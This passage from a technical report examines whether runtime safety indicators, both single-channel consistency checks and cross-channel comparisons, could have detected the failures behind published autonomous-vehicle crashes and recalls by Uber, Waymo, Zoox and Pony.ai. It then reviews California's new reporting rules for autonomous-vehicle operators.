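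Ward's own analysis of 6,584 disengagements from 2023 attributes 1,926 of them (29%) to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. However, companies tend to reuse wording, and the reports contained only 312 distinct descriptions, each appearing about 21 times on average. One company's stock phrase could therefore account for much of the 29%. Ward's categories also do not separate faults from insufficiencies, so they give no basis for updating the five-to-one ratio.

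The latest figures are no easier to interpret. Companies logged over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department does not intend the reports for comparing companies, and they leave out driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated from the state's data that Nuro, a delivery and robotaxi company, drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could explain the drop.

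### Crashes and recalls with a published cause

Crash investigations and recall notices give more detail about individual failures. In the table, A is the system that was driving and B is a hypothetical second channel. The last two columns are inferred from the published causes, not calculated from the cars' data.

| Event | Published cause | Would single-channel indicators have fired? | Would cross-channel indicators have fired? |
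|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Label for a pedestrian kept changing | Probably, from the changes of label | Probably, if B tracked her |
| Zoox hard braking, recalled 2025 | Overcautious reaction to a cyclist | Yes, from smoothness | Probably, if B planned to drive on |
| Zoox moving off beside a person, recalled 2025 | Lost track of someone lying next to the car | Possibly, from the disappearance | Probably, if B kept track |
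| Waymo and a towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong prediction | Possibly, from lasting prediction errors | Probably, if B predicted differently |
| Zoox crash in Las Vegas, 2025 | Overconfident prediction | Probably only late | Possibly, if B allowed for the other car stopping |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Wrong decision to drive on | Only with a check for this rule | Probably, if B stayed put |
| Waymo and a flooded road, 2026 | Slowed for flood water instead of stopping | Only with a check for floods | Probably, if B planned to stop |
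| Zoox and heavy smoke, 2026 | Smoke not detected | Unlikely | Only if B detected it |

Every judgment in the last column depends on B interpreting the scene correctly, and the published causes don't show how likely that is. The cases are also a biased sample, because a failure that an indicator caught in time would probably not have led to a crash or a recall.

Some reports describe the cause too vaguely to show which kind of indicator could have detected the failure. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its software detected the barriers or to how it responded to them. Catching a missed barrier would require a comparison between channels, while the channel's own collision test might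 catch a bad response to a barrier it had detected.

### Outputs that changed from moment to moment

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing a street with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her, Smart Cities Dive reported. Each change reset the tracking, so the software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path, according to the news article *Blind Spot*. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle and dropped that plan.

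A check that an object keeps the same label over time would probably have raised an alarm early. Kang and colleagues' version of this check missed most wrong labels, but in Tempe the label changed repeatedly. None of Selva Kumar's thirteen metrics compares labels. Plan consistency might not have responded until the planned swerve. At 40 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² has to start at least 1.1 seconds before the expected impact to stop in time, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to react after the planned swerve.

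Uber's later software offers some evidence of what a different channel would have done. Uber told investigators that this software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. If it had been running as channel B, its plan would have differed sharply from channel A's. This is close to a best case for a second channel, though, because Uber had revised the software after this crash.

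An alarm alone might not have saved the pedestrian. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions were known to behave erratically. Counting label changes across many test drives could have been more useful. If the software often relabelled pedestrians in this way, the count could have exposed the weakness before the crash.

Lost objects are another kind of change. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi company Zoox describes a rare case in which a stopped or barely moving car may lose track of a person lying right next to it and then move off. A person last seen beside the car is unlikely to have vanished, so a check on disappearing objects could flag the loss. But objects next to a car often leave its sensors' view, which is the main source of false alarms for Selva Kumar's prediction score.

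Zoox's hard braking is the clearest example of a failure that a smoothness indicator can detect. Unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. One cause was that the software could brake too hard for a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the light turned green, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025). A smoothness indicator would detect the braking but could not show whether it was necessary. If channel B also detected the cyclist but planned to drive on, the difference between the two channels' plans would give engineers a reason to examine that stop.

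### Steady errors and the towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi in that lane came up from behind and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Waymo concluded that its software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed this way, and recalled 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

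The second car ran the same software as the first and also hit the pickup, even though it encountered the truck at a different time and place and had its own sensor readings. Two copies of the software in one car would have had even more in common, so they would probably have made the same wrong prediction, and no cross-channel indicator would have fired. Hanselaar and colleagues also conclude, from the design alone, that two identical systems cannot detect functional insufficiencies by checking each other.

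Running the copies slightly out of step, as Tandem's computers did, would probably not have helped either. That method works when a failure depends on a momentary state, but the pickup stayed at its odd angle for minutes. Waymo does not say whether any of its other cars passed the pickup safely, so the collisions do not prove that the software failed every time.

If B had assumed that the pickup would keep moving as it had been, the risk cross-check could have found a collision in A's plan. A single-channel indicator might also have detected the problem, because the pickup persistently failed to follow the truck as an ordinary trailer would. At ten updates a second, each error would have been small, so a monitor that adds up errors over time, like Guo and Su's, suits this case better than Selva Kumar's score, which checks only one update ahead.

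In the Zoox crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, errors had less time to add up. A passenger car approached slowly from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that it would continue, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped and the two collided (Claims Journal, 2025). Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other car's behaviour.

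An indicator based on the predictor's own uncertainty would therefore have helped little, and a check of predictions against events could have raised an alarm only after the other car had begun to stop. At 40 mph, the robotaxi travels 18 metres each second. A second channel might have allowed for the car stopping, but it could also have made the same prediction, since the other driver's intention was hard to read. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this is a difficult input, on which separately developed channels tend to fail together.

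Another company, Avride, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its system could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", so its confidence could also be misleading.

Both kinds of indicator could miss a failure to detect smoke. Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). If channel A doesn't detect the smoke, its outputs can stay consistent, so a single-channel indicator can miss the failure. Comparison with channel B would expose the error only if B could recognize smoke, and requirements that omitted smoke could easily affect both channels.

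### Correct detection and the wrong response

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, but it slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and began by restricting where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

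The case resembles the simulated tests in which Hanselaar and colleagues made a plan ignore a pedestrian that the channel had correctly detected. The channel's own world model contained the necessary information, so a single-channel test could have rejected the plan if it checked for deep water and not only for collisions with other road users. A second channel would have helped only if it had planned to stop.

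The school-bus recall involves a traffic rule rather than a physical hazard. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then sometimes drove on too early because the software classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo traced the behaviour to a new prediction method in its software release of 20 August 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 3,067 affected vehicles and 12 police citations but no collisions.

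A single-channel check could have caught the violation by testing whether the car was moving past a bus while its own world model showed the stop arm extended. Plan consistency would not have been a reliable warning, because a plan also changes when a car correctly starts moving. A collision test would pass any plan in which the car hit nobody.

The rate of such events across the fleet revealed the problem. Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating why Waymo's cars were passing more stopped school buses. The fix reached all affected cars by 17 November. A count of violations of a specific rule served as a safety performance indicator (SPI), although only after cars had broken the rule in traffic.

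Running the previous release in the background might have given an earlier warning. The behaviour appeared only with the August update, so the old software would presumably have stayed stopped where the new software moved off, and the two plans would have diverged. Running an older version can help detect a mistake introduced by an update, but it is a poor safeguard against weaknesses that both versions share.

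### A consistency check that led to a crash

A false alarm can also cause harm. In October 2021, a test car operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the crash to a diagnostic check that could report a mismatch in the car's location because of a tiny rounding difference. The false report shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

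That account does not specify which locations the check compared, so the check could have been either kind of indicator. The case supports Drago and colleagues' finding, from their model of highway driving, that needless disagreements can make a system less safe if the response to them is risky. The false alarm would have been harmless if the software had only recorded the mismatch for engineers to review.

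### Production vehicles with a second system

Manufacturers explain the design of their second systems better than the results. Mobileye's guardian, which checks the primary system's output, and the safety checks in BMW's Personal Pilot L3 are both closer to a risk cross-check than to a similarity score, because they test whether an output is acceptable rather than how closely two outputs match.

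Neither description amounts to a measured detection rate. Calculating one would require labelled scenes or another independent reference.

Zoox has a more limited second system, which runs separately and in parallel, detects impacts and alerts the company's remote staff. Zoox gives this as one reason that losing track of a person beside the car is not a risk at higher speeds. The system can detect a collision that the main software missed, but it cannot warn of one in advance.

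Outsiders are unlikely to fill the gap from test reports. Fu and colleagues note that California's disengagement reports and the road-test videos do not show a car's separate channels, so readers cannot tell from them whether one channel was right when another failed.

### What operators have to report

California dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they had not provided meaningful safety insights, partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report several narrower kinds of event:

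| Event | What counts | What it could reveal about the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Mostly lasting problems, including faults |
| Hard braking | Braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Poor smoothness, but not whether the stop was needed |
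| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human driver, on site or remote, or has to be retrieved | Stalling, and problems that stop several cars at once |

The definition of system failure may make faults look more common than they did in the old reports. A dead sensor clearly meets the definition. If a detector misses one cyclist for two seconds and then works normally, that may not count as a failure to drive reliably, even though cross-channel indicators are meant to detect this kind of insufficiency. The new figures will therefore not be comparable with the five-to-one ratio from 2021.

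Hard braking is the closest of the three to an established indicator, although reports are required only for vehicles with testing permits. Each report must state the kind of object the car detected and braked for, but reports of braking for a real cyclist and for a falsely detected one could look identical. A car that fails to brake, as when it drives past a stopped school bus, produces no hard-braking report.

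Immobilization reports must record whether several cars from the same company stopped at the same time. This can reveal failures shared across a fleet, such as those in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The reports do not have to include a comparison of the channels inside each car.

Federal rules also require companies to report crashes, and they reported 927 to NHTSA in the 12 months before the California State Assembly's hearing in June 2026. Crashes are too rare and too varied to use for tuning an indicator, and crash reports cannot show how often it fired when nothing was wrong.

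California also requires companies applying to test without a driver to describe their safety case, including how they handle faults and functional insufficiencies. This lets regulators ask which SPIs support each claim, but companies only have to describe the evidence, not submit all of it.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for Britain, came closer to covering both kinds of indicator. It assessed measures that a regulator could collect once vehicles are in use, including acceleration, jerk and time to collision. For perception, it considered two single-channel checks, which track changes in how a car classifies objects and differences between predicted and actual trajectories. It also considered a monitoring system independent of the one that drives, which would allow a cross-channel comparison.

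They wanted such early signs because deaths are too rare to be a quick measure of safety. Showing with 95% confidence that slow automated vehicles match the fatality rate on Britain's urban roads would take over 600 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 20 mph would need almost 35 years to cover that distance. Indicators produce data much sooner, but Perren and colleagues cautioned that no one had yet established how closely indicators correlate with crashes involving automated vehicles.
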